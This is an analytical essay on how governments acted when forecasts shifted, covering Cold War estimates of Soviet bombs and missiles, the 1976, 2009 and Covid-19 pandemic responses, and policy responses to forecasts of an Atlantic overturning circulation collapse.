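Truman also ordered a general review of American strategy. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had offered the review to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who hoped to use it to delay the hydrogen bomb. The National Security Council had already ordered a broad assessment of the country's commitments and military power on 5 January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*.

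The National Security Council responded with *NSC 68* (1950), a secret report that called for a rapid military build-up. It made a new forecast that the Soviet stockpile would grow from 10–20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 to 200 in mid-1954. Planners assumed that about half of the bombs would reach their targets and that 100 explosions would seriously damage the United States, so they treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger.

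In July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had put the maximum Soviet stockpile in 1955 at 20 bombs if the first one came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. The new figure was at least four times as large and was for a year earlier. After expecting the first Soviet bomb too late, the agencies seem to have overestimated how fast the Soviets could make more, at least at first. The table in NSC 68 showed 25–45 bombs by mid-1951, but Burr reports that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of that year and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

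Much of NSC 68 did not depend on these numbers. It described the Soviet threat as the same in character as in a 1948 policy paper but "more immediate than had previously been estimated", and it kept the earlier paper's objectives. It also warned that the Soviet army could overrun most of Western Europe, which the army could have attempted without atomic bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* quotes Acheson explaining that the report was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, which suggests he saw the new forecast partly as a means of persuasion.

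The build-up recommended in NSC-68 was not funded until war broke out in Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes a report that seemed destined for obscurity until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Truman had planned a defence budget of about $13 billion for the coming fiscal year, and it ended up near $48 billion. The Soviet atomic test contributed indirectly, since Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion.

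### Sputnik and the missile gap

The next surprise led officials to overestimate Soviet weapons. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower, now president, had already appointed a panel under H. Rowan Gaither to study civil defence. The panel reported in November that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters on a huge scale. Its conclusions leaked to the press in December.

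Intelligence agencies gave their forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, joint papers in which an agency could record its dissent in a footnote. The number of ICBMs they expected the Soviet Union to have in 1961 fell steadily as that year approached.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
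| August 1960 | 50–200, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |

The forecasts fell partly because analysts had relied heavily in 1958 on what Soviet factories could produce in a determined effort, while by 1960 they were trying to judge what the Soviet government planned to build. The early rockets were bulky and awkward to launch, and Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few while engineers worked on better ones. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

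When evidence was thin, each armed service tended to give the estimate that suited its budget. The air force, which operated America's bombers and would operate its ICBMs, gave the highest estimates. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In August 1960 the air force expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the army and navy expected 50. In September 1961, after satellite photographs had persuaded the other agencies to accept an estimate of 10–25 launchers, the air force still estimated about 50. An outsider could have predicted this ranking from the services' interests alone, but that doesn't prove anyone was dishonest. Air force officers may have sincerely expected the Soviets to want what they themselves wanted.

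Eisenhower resisted the most expensive proposals. U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no deployed ICBMs, although they covered too little of the country to rule them out. The photographs were his best evidence, but he could not cite them publicly without revealing the flights. He had also seen a similar alarm about Soviet bombers fade. He thought the United States needed enough weapons to retaliate, not as many missiles as the Soviets had, and he feared that unlimited military spending would damage the economy. He did accept roughly $1.3 billion in extra defence money, which Congress approved in February 1958, four months after Sputnik, and his administration accelerated several missile programmes.

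### Kennedy and the Minuteman force

John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that Eisenhower had let the Soviets get ahead in missiles. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The White House disowned the remark, and Kennedy said the government had not finished studying the question. In March he asked Congress for more missile submarines and for double the production capacity for Minuteman, an ICBM kept in underground silos, ready to fire.

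The September estimate then removed the original justification. Kennedy's administration made the new picture public on 21 October, when McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. But the administration did not reverse the March increases, and it went on to plan a larger force. Eisenhower had left plans for roughly 500 Minuteman missiles. McNamara settled on 1,000 in 1964, and the air force finished deploying them in 1967.

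That number resulted largely from domestic bargaining. Air force leaders had asked for several thousand missiles, so 1,000 could seem restrained. The journalist David Halberstam described a meeting at which McNamara agreed with White House advisers that 450 missiles would do the same job as 950, but told Kennedy that 950 was the fewest he could take to Congress without being "murdered". If the story is accurate, officials knew they were buying more missiles than deterrence required. The episode is a clear example of a ratchet, in which a measure outlasts the forecast that justified it.

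The two errors affected policy differently. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb sooner than forecast, and officials responded mostly to the test itself. A better forecast might have improved their decisions but would probably not have prevented the expansion. The missile gap existed only in forecasts, so the measures taken in response depended much more on the error. Correcting that error changed public statements within weeks but had little effect on the size of the force, whereas the upward revision after Sputnik had brought new money in four months.

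The missile build-up can still be defended. American bombers were concentrated on a small number of bases, and missiles in hardened silos were much more likely to survive an attack. That was a good reason to build Minuteman, but it does not explain why the country needed 1,000 of them. Lead times are a stronger argument for the number. Missiles ordered in 1961 would serve in the middle and late 1960s, so planners needed to forecast the Soviet force several years ahead, and the estimate of 10–25 launchers in September 1961 was little guide to that. American analysts then underestimated the pace of Soviet ICBM construction for several years, and by the end of 1969 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

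McNamara defended the decision on similar grounds in a 1967 speech. He said that the United States could have built a smaller arsenal with better information about Soviet plans, but that in 1961 it had to insure against a build-up the Soviets were capable of. He also acknowledged that each side's forces gave the other a reason to expand. The 1,000 Minutemen may therefore have helped cause the later Soviet build-up, which makes that build-up weak evidence that the American one was necessary.

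## What did health authorities do when pandemic forecasts jumped?

An epidemic can double several times in a fortnight, and forecasts of its death toll can change just as quickly. They can also fall sharply once doctors have seen enough patients. Health authorities therefore have to spend money or restrict people's lives while the forecasts are still changing.

| Episode | Deaths that officials had in mind | First funded or binding response | What then happened |
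|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1976 | No official figure, but a comparison with 1918 | Money for vaccine, two months after scientists identified the virus | No pandemic |
| UK, 2009 | 65,000 at worst | More antiviral drugs, 5 days after the world learned of the outbreak | 457 deaths |
| UK, March 2020 | 510,000 in Great Britain if nobody did anything | Closure of pubs and restaurants, 4 days after that projection | About 48,000 first-wave deaths in England |
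| England, December 2021 | 600–6,000 a day at the peak without tighter rules | No tightening beyond rules already in force | A peak below 300 a day |

### Fort Dix, 1976

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died, the public health specialist Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios. The soldier had caught a swine flu virus of the type that scientists blamed for the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

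Fineberg and the historian Richard Neustadt later studied the government's response for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes a decision that moved quickly up the hierarchy. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), consulted the agency's outside advisers on 10 March, then proposed vaccinating the whole population. He called a swine flu epidemic the following winter a strong possibility, but gave no numerical probability, and argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. Theodore Cooper, the senior doctor in the health department, endorsed the plan. President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and announced the programme the same day, and Congress approved $135 million in April.

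Nobody then found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix, even during the southern hemisphere's winter, but the programme continued. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the government liable for injuries. Vaccination began in October and, by the usual estimate, reached about 45 million people. Officials stopped it in December because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and sometimes fatal condition, soon after vaccination. There was roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

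Neustadt and Fineberg point out that officials never decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it. Manufacturers needed months to produce it, so they had to start in the spring, but doctors could have waited to inject it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, suggested making the vaccine and holding it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He also asked what information might change the group's mind. But he was mild and did not press his points, and some colleagues only vaguely remembered him mentioning a stockpile.

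A serious argument against Alexander's idea was that flu can cross a country in weeks and vaccinating 200 million people also takes weeks, so a government that waited for a second outbreak might protect many of them too late. That justifies early vaccination if a pandemic is fairly likely. But by October, eight months had passed without another outbreak, which should have made one seem much less likely. Nobody had agreed in advance how many months without an outbreak would justify stopping the vaccinations. Ford's personal announcement probably also made stopping harder. Neustadt and Fineberg thought he should have stayed in the background, and considered this too obvious to need arguing.

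### Sleeping contracts

In the 2000s, British planners were preparing for bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and the worst case in the UK's plan was 750,000 extra deaths, according to *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the British response.

In 2007 the UK government signed what officials called sleeping contracts with two vaccine makers, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter. The contracts took effect only if the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a full pandemic (Phase 6). The UK could then claim 30 million to 132 million doses. Without the contracts, other countries might have bought the companies' entire output first. The World Bank's later pandemic bonds also depended on preset conditions, but paid out money instead of vaccine.

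A new flu virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. On 27 April British ministers heard that Mexico had reported 149 deaths among 878 cases, although laboratories had confirmed only 18 of the deaths as H1N1. Two days later, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that the government would increase its stockpile of antiviral drugs from 33.5 million to 50 million.

By early May, the British cases looked milder than the pandemic flu of 1968. On 8 May scientific advisers nevertheless recommended ordering vaccine immediately, since it would take four to six months to produce. WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June, and on 26 June the British government signed contracts for 132 million doses, enough for two per person.

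During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, UK officials published planning figures three times. Their worst case for deaths fell from 65,000 in July to 19,000 in early September. On 22 October, the day after vaccination began, they cut it to 1,000 further deaths. The UK had recorded 457 deaths in total by March 2010.

The July figure was too high mainly because far fewer people fell ill than it assumed. It allowed for 19 million ill people, of whom up to 0.35% would die. Williams (2010), reporting on the review for Public Finance, puts the number of ill people at 800,000, about 24 times fewer. About 0.06% of them died, a rate only six times lower than the assumed maximum. Hine explains that many people already had some immunity and many infections were too mild for doctors to notice, so modellers did not know how many people had caught the virus.

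The government also ended up with more vaccine than it needed. In July, fearing production problems, it had raised its order from GSK to 90 million doses. Trials in October then showed that one dose of GSK's vaccine was enough for most people. Baxter's contract had a break clause that let the government cancel later deliveries, but GSK had refused to include one. The government eventually persuaded GSK to deliver just under 35 million doses instead.

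Whether this was an overreaction depends on what officials could have known in June. The response cost £1.2 billion, and according to Williams the government had spent more than half of that in anticipation of a flu epidemic. Hine judged the response proportionate and dismissed criticism of its value for money as hindsight, since the vaccine was insurance against a severe virus. Her argument seems to justify buying vaccine, but her findings make the case for buying so much look weaker. She found that on 11 May ministers had in effect chosen to cover everyone, before officials had given them a full set of options. The scientific advice on how many people to cover dated from 2007 and was about bird flu.

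The government ordered 132 million doses because ministers wanted to cover everyone, scientists expected each person to need two doses, and the contracts made it hard to order a large amount and cancel later. WHO's declaration did not force the government to buy that many, since the contracts allowed it to take 30 million. Hine recommended that future contracts leave the final quantity flexible.

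### A pandemic defined by spread

Three decades after his study of swine flu, Fineberg chaired the international review of the 2009 pandemic, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). WHO's phases measured only how far a virus had spread (Fineberg 2014, *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*), so a mild virus could reach Phase 6 and activate the same contracts as a deadly one. His committee wanted WHO to measure severity too, and Hine wanted British ministers to have more flexible triggers than the phases.

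Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors who blamed the fuss on WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". Other critics accused WHO of rushing its pandemic declaration because it would trigger vaccine orders. Fineberg rejects this because WHO waited until sustained spread in several regions was beyond dispute. But he thinks WHO invited suspicion by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

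Fineberg was at least as worried about underreaction as about overreaction. WHO sent 78 million doses of vaccine to 77 countries, but mostly long after they would have done the most good. His committee concluded that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic and had been lucky that this one was not severe.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Many people took the figure of 65,000 as a prediction, although England's chief medical officer had carefully explained that it was not.

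A forecast is an estimate of what is likely to happen, while a scenario is a calculation of what would happen under certain assumptions, which the modeller may consider unlikely. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a UK government report on Covid-19, describes scenarios as a way to show the possible effects of different policy choices. Events seldom test a scenario directly, because governments and the public often respond to it by changing the conditions it assumes. The scenario can still be wrong if those conditions would not have led to the predicted deaths.

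Hine found some unease about how reasonable Britain's "reasonable worst case" scenarios were. Modellers chose a pessimistic value for each quantity, such as the share of people falling ill and the share of those who die, and then combined them. If three independent quantities each have a 10% chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all three will be is only 0.1%.

Ministers also expected too much of the early models. Hine wrote that modellers are not "court astrologers" and that they had little data in the spring of 2009. By the end of the first wave they had enough data to forecast the second wave very accurately, but the government never used these forecasts publicly and continued to publish worst cases. Hine thought ministers should choose deliberately between preparing for the worst case and planning for the most likely outcome while watching for signs that they were wrong.

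### March 2020, day by day

The jump in the British Covid-19 forecast was smaller than it looked, because the governments' worst case was already that up to 80% of people would be infected. On 2 March, the government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, reported likely sustained transmission in the UK in its *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). Ten days later, the government asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for a week.

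On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9. Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. Those projections made headlines, but the report's assessment of the British government's existing plan mattered more for policy. The government had been planning to slow the epidemic without stopping it, for example by isolating the sick and protecting the old. The team calculated that even the best version of this approach would result in about 250,000 deaths and require eight times as many intensive care beds as the country could provide. It had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, after data from Italy and the UK led it to roughly double its estimate of how many patients would need intensive care.

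That day the government advised, but did not require, everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and whole households to stay at home if one member had symptoms.

On 18 March, England's chief medical officer warned the prime minister that London's 800 intensive care beds would be full in 15 days. In his paper, extracts of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published, he assumed that numbers were doubling every five to six days. More than 100 of the beds were occupied, so it would take about three doublings to fill them all. The same day, the government announced that schools would close.

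Two days later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) gave a worse estimate, with intensive care cases doubling every three to five days. If they doubled every three days, London's beds would fill in nine days instead of fifteen. New measures would take two to three weeks to reduce admissions, so the modellers thought London would very likely run out of beds by the end of March even if the government acted that day. The government ordered pubs, restaurants and gyms to close that evening, and on 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told people to stay at home. Hospitals coped partly by creating more beds.

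The doubling time matters so much because it determines how much infections grow during a week's delay. Infections multiply by 2.6 in a week if they double every five days, and by five if they double every three days. A government that believes the slower figure when the faster one is correct will therefore badly underestimate how much infections will grow while it waits to see whether its advice has worked. Waiting had little value here in any case, because according to another official paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, reliable data on the existing measures would take two to three weeks to arrive, too late to inform decisions about further ones.

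### The week before lockdown

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in November 2025 that the UK's four governments had no choice but to lock down by 23 March 2020, and that this was their own fault. None of them had planned for a lockdown. If they had introduced the measures of 16 March earlier, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* adds that, given how high infections were by then, the lockdown should have come a week earlier.

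An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) criticizes her estimate that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. It accuses the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affect mortality, and suggests that the inquiry's choice of witnesses made the conclusion predictable.

The estimate depends on how much the lockdown order added to what people were already doing. Many had begun to avoid each other after 16 March or earlier. If that alone would have brought infections down, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives. The estimate seems to allow for some of this, since it implies that a week's delay nearly doubled deaths, whereas unchecked growth would have multiplied them by at least 2.6. A critic could reasonably argue that it should allow for more.

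The figure also covers deaths only up to 1 July 2020. Some of the people whom an earlier lockdown would have saved might have died in the next wave, although by then doctors had better treatments and vaccines were closer. The 23,000 figure is therefore best treated as a model's estimate of first-wave deaths avoided, and it could be considerably too high or too low. Whatever the exact number, the case for acting sooner was already strong on 16 March, when ministers knew that infections were growing exponentially and that any measure would take weeks to relieve hospitals.

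### Places that moved sooner

Denmark announced on 11 March that it would close schools and send most public employees home. No one there had yet died of Covid-19, while the UK had recorded more than 300 deaths by 23 March. The Danish government went further than its health agency had recommended, and acted five days before the Imperial team published its projections.

Denmark had recorded about 600 deaths by the end of June, about 100 per million people. Hallett's figures imply about 850 per million in England. The timing of the lockdowns cannot explain the whole gap, because the countries also differed in how many infected travellers had arrived and how they counted deaths. But the comparison shows that a government could act before it had a dramatic forecast.

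Scotland in autumn 2020 is a closer comparison, since it faced the same virus as England and had much the same scientific advice. Hallett found that the Scottish government responded to outbreaks with swift, strict local measures. Cases grew more gradually in Scotland, and it avoided a national lockdown that autumn. England relied on weaker measures, such as limiting gatherings to six people, and locked down on 5 November. Hallett thinks a short lockdown in September might have made the November one shorter, or even unnecessary. Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for a week, and cases rose by 25%.

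Scotland lost its advantage that winter, when the faster-spreading Alpha variant drove up cases in all four UK nations. Their governments all kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas until infections reached critical levels.

### Omicron

The Omicron variant reached the UK in late November 2021, and cases were soon doubling every two to three days. Within days, England made masks compulsory in shops and on public transport. In December it told people to work from home if they could and required Covid passes at large events. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine projected 25,000 to 75,000 deaths in England by the end of April 2022 if the government did nothing more. The government's advisers also received scenarios with 600 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak.

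The cabinet met on 20 December and decided to wait for more data. Within three days, two British analyses found that people with Omicron were much less likely to need hospital care than people with the earlier Delta variant. England did not tighten its rules, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did. Deaths in England peaked below 300 a day.

These were scenarios too, so the modellers were not necessarily wrong. Several assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, which nobody could yet rule out, though doctors in South Africa had reported milder illness. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling committee, said at the time that decision-makers were generally interested in situations where they would have to make a decision. Modellers who work on that basis will produce few scenarios in which little happens, so ministers could not judge how likely a bad winter was by counting the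 bad scenarios.

The case for waiting was better than in March 2020, because useful data on severity was only days away and the booster programme was protecting more people every day. But infections were doubling every few days, so the cabinet was taking a risk by waiting. Hallett stresses that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or if vaccines had worked less well. She also notes that advisers had repeatedly identified a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, yet the governments had no detailed plans for one. Her criticism of the planning holds even if the decision on 20 December was reasonable.

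### Did each episode shape the next?

People remembered 1976 when swine flu returned. In June 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) compared the two outbreaks and discussed whether the American government would repeat its mistakes. The British government partly made the separation that Alexander had wanted. It bought vaccine for everyone but offered it first to high-risk groups and health workers, then to children under five. In January 2010, its advisers recommended against offering it to other healthy people. But there is no sign that this approach came from studying 1976. Hine attributes the order of priority to limited early supplies and the later decision to falling infections.

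Hallett thinks that in February 2020 the four governments relied partly on misleading assurances that the UK was well prepared. The experience of 2009 may have contributed to that confidence, since the plans had appeared to work. Hine had praised them highly, but she also warned against complacency and noted that the pandemic had not fully tested the parts of the plan outside health care. The mildness of the 2009 pandemic may also have made ministers complacent, but Hallett gives a different explanation, and research has mixed findings about whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

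The clearest evidence that lessons did not carry over is that British ministers delayed in March 2020 and again that autumn, when they had better data and most of the same people were in charge. Hallett calls the repeated delay "inexcusable". Officials also used the phrase "reasonable worst case" for Covid-19, although Hine had asked the health departments in 2010 to reconsider it because people so easily misunderstood it.

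## What do governments do when a climate tipping point looks nearer?

Officials may wait decades to learn whether a forecast of a climate tipping point was right, compared with weeks for most epidemic forecasts, and by then the change may be irreversible. The most discussed example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that keeps northern Europe mild. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools until it is dense enough to sink, and returns south thousands of metres down. The flow averages about 17 million cubic metres a second, or 17 sverdrups.

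The Atlantic circulation partly sustains itself because it carries salt north, which helps the water there sink. Global warming heats the northern water and dilutes it with rain and meltwater from Greenland, so less of it sinks and the flow weakens. A weaker flow carries less salt north, which weakens it further. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a system can have two stable states, as Keating recounts in the Carbon Brief guide *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* Once enough fresh water has pushed the system into the weak state, returning to the earlier conditions does not restore the strong state.

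Keating cites a modelling study in which a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation cooled north-west Europe more than moderate global warming heated it, with cold extremes of about −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo. In another modelling study, a collapse largely ended arable farming in the UK. In the models, the circulation takes up to a century, or sometimes longer, to reach its new weak state after tipping.

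### The official view and a date for collapse

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, concluded that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would very likely weaken this century. It had "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. That phrase describes the strength of the evidence, so a minister cannot convert it into a probability of collapse. Earlier assessments had expressed high confidence, according to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, and the IPCC lowered it even though none of the newest models showed a collapse this century. Those models leave out Greenland's meltwater, and many researchers think they make the circulation too stable.

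In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, the Danish researchers Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to avoid the models' weaknesses by using observations to look for signs that the AMOC was losing stability. Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in, and subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming.

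A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow. In their model,

variance = noise² / (2 × recovery rate)

and the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the distance to the tipping point. If the noise stays constant and the variance doubles, the recovery rate has halved and three-quarters of the distance has gone. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the AMOC was approaching the threshold at a steady pace, and extrapolated to a collapse around the middle of this century.

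*The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* (Scimex) reported the original range for the collapse, 2025 to 2095. The researchers later found two coding errors, which they disclosed in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), and the corrected range is 2037 to 2109. The earliest date moved from two years after the paper's publication to fourteen.

Critics object to the method more than to the arithmetic. It treats more variable temperatures as a sign of lost stability, but they could have another cause. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a literature review produced partly by AI, cites modelling in which the same warning signs grew in systems that had no tipping point. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* that nobody can predict the date of a collapse this way. Niklas Boers, a co-author, told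 Carbon Brief that the AMOC has moved closer to a possible tipping point, but that predicting when it will tip "just doesn't work".

Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, added fresh water to a complex climate model until its AMOC collapsed, then looked for a physical rather than statistical sign that preceded the collapse. They found one in the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Data for the real ocean suggested that the AMOC is "on route to tipping", though the paper gives no date. They also found that the older statistical signs depended on the years analysed, which is a further reason to doubt the mid-century estimate.

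Their result depends on adding fresh water to the model. In a separate comparison of eight models, the circulation recovered in half once researchers stopped adding the water. They said their experiments were not realistic projections of the future. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that meltwater has little effect on how abrupt or reversible future changes would be.

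### Collapsed by 2100, or committed to collapse?

Studies from 2025 seemed to conflict. A study of 34 models in *Nature* found that the AMOC was unlikely to collapse this century, even under extreme conditions, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Drijfhout, Rahmstorf and their co-authors (2025) ran models past 2100, the year when most simulations stop. According to Keating, the AMOC eventually shut down in 67% of runs with very high emissions, 30% with medium emissions and 25% with low emissions. These are shares of model runs, so they are only a rough guide to the real chance.

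The two results are compatible because they concern different events. The *Nature* study defined a collapse as a flow below 6 sverdrups. Van Westen, who worked on the longer simulations, points out that the AMOC could still be at 12 sverdrups in 2100 and already be shutting down. Another 2025 study he worked on found that a collapse could begin as early as 2063 with medium emissions, and put the threshold at about 2.5°C of warming, down from an earlier estimate of 4°C. A government that wants to prevent a collapse should care about when it becomes unavoidable, while one planning winter heating can use the later date.

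The AMOC may not have a single tipping temperature. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) raised carbon dioxide at different speeds in one climate model with added fresh water. The circulation began to collapse at about 2°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year, but did not collapse even at 5.5°C when it rose by 0.5. If the real ocean behaves similarly, warming more slowly to the same final temperature would reduce the risk of collapse.

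Scientists also disagree about whether the AMOC has already weakened. In 2013, the IPCC saw no observational evidence of a long-term decline. In 2019 it had medium confidence that there had been one, but in 2021 it had only low confidence. *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (Rahmstorf and Caesar, 2026) compiles 11 records that all show a decline over their full length, though only six pass the usual test of statistical significance. The direct measurements fell by about 1.9 sverdrups in 20 years, but a trend that steep would appear by chance about one time in six. Several of the other records use climate models to convert temperature or salinity into an estimate of the flow, so they may share errors. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion.

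Forecasts of AMOC weakening have also become more pessimistic. A 2026 paper by Portmann and colleagues used observations to correct the models and projected that the AMOC will weaken by 51% (±8 percentage points) by 2100, compared with an uncorrected average of 32% (±37). Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* quotes an outside scientist, Thornalley, who cautions that it remains uncertain how well models can simulate the AMOC.

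### What governments did

In September 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited proposals for a five-year programme to find early signs of tipping (The Next Web, 2024). The programme focused on the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland that is closely linked to the AMOC. Its budget was £81 million (National Oceanography Centre, 2025). The call came 13 months after Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's paper and seven months after van Westen's. These intervals are only a rough measure of policy lag, since ARIA may already have been planning the programme when the papers appeared.

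The agency has since raised the budget to £114 million and wants a basic working system by 2030, according to ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points*. But an article on the agency's work published by WWF acknowledges that such a system "may not even be possible".

In October 2024, climate scientists warned Nordic governments in their *Open Letter by Climate Scientists to the Nordic Council of Ministers* that earlier assessments had "greatly underestimated" the risk of a major change in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). The council, through which those governments cooperate, sponsored a workshop a year later and published *A Nordic Perspective on AMOC Tipping* in February 2026. The report recommended acting now to prevent a collapse, assessing the risks and investing in observation. Sweden's weather agency, SMHI, calls it "a serious possibility" that the AMOC will pass its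 tipping point before 2100 and almost completely collapse in the following century (*Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping*, 2026).

Iceland's government moved faster. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, its climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, briefed colleagues after new research appeared in August 2025, and in September the National Security Council designated a possible collapse as a national security risk. The month before, the Ditlevsens' *Author Correction* (2025) had moved the best-known forecast to a later date.

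Jóhannsson said that ministries would be on alert and coordinate a response (Withers and Jacobsen, 2025, *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current's possible collapse*). The ministries were examining risks to energy, food, infrastructure and transport, and working on a disaster preparedness policy. This gives them work to do, but it is not yet a funded or binding measure. Iceland later proposed joint monitoring and preparedness planning to the other Nordic countries, and the Icelandic government said their ministers responded positively (Arctic Portal, *Iceland Receives Strong Support for AMOC Initiative*).

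Other governments mostly asked for more research. The Finnish prime minister's office funded *AMOC tipping point preparation in Finland (HIIPUVA)*, a project on the consequences for Finland and the Baltic. Norway wanted new research before deciding whether to classify the AMOC as a security risk. In Ireland, scientists briefed the prime minister and a parliamentary committee. A British minister told parliament in 2024 that the government had "not assessed the effect" of a slowdown or collapse. In late 2025, the British government was still citing studies that found an abrupt collapse unlikely this century.

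No government appears to have tightened an emissions target because of these forecasts. *Collapse of a Key Ocean Current System Could Be Locked In* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Nordic ministers discussed the AMOC at a side event of the November 2026 UN climate summit in Turkey, but the summit ended without a negotiated agreement. Adaptation plans have barely changed either. *AMOC collapse is a nightmare for the United Kingdom* (Ten Brinke, 2026) describes current British policy as based on a world 3–4°C warmer.

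### Money for monitoring and little else?

Governments have paid for new research while letting some existing measurements lapse. The longest continuous record of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) comes from RAPID, a line of instruments moored across the Atlantic at about 26° north. *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure* (Gunnarsson, Chafik and colleagues, May 2026) rated RAPID's funding "critical". One American grant was due to end that June with no certain replacement, and a proposed US budget would abolish the office that supports another part of the array. Losing any one contribution would end the record.

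Britain's contribution costs about £700,000 a year, excluding some operating costs, and is at risk from 2027. ARIA's £114 million would cover it for about 160 years. OSNAP, a newer array farther north, depends on five countries, and one Dutch scientist has kept the Netherlands' part going for twelve years on successive research grants. In 2024, the year of the open letter and ARIA's first call, Scotland's government stopped maintaining its moorings between the Faroes and Shetland for lack of money. The European Union's new OceanEye initiative has €50 million to coordinate observations, but not to make them.

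Research agencies like to fund new ideas, and they see keeping the same instruments in the water for decades as maintenance. A new forecast gives them a reason to start a programme, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone responsible for the old one.

### Why emissions targets stayed where they were

When scientists disagree, governments can choose which forecast to use. Iceland acted on research that alarmed it, while Britain cited less alarming research. But the disagreement explains less of how governments respond than it seems to, because scientists who disagree about the danger recommend much the same remedy. A 2024 Finnish policy brief, reported by The Barents Observer, described a shutdown this century as unlikely but still called limiting warming the most effective way to prevent one. If disagreement were the main obstacle to action, governments would also have had a strong reason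 to protect RAPID, since a longer record would help settle the disagreement.

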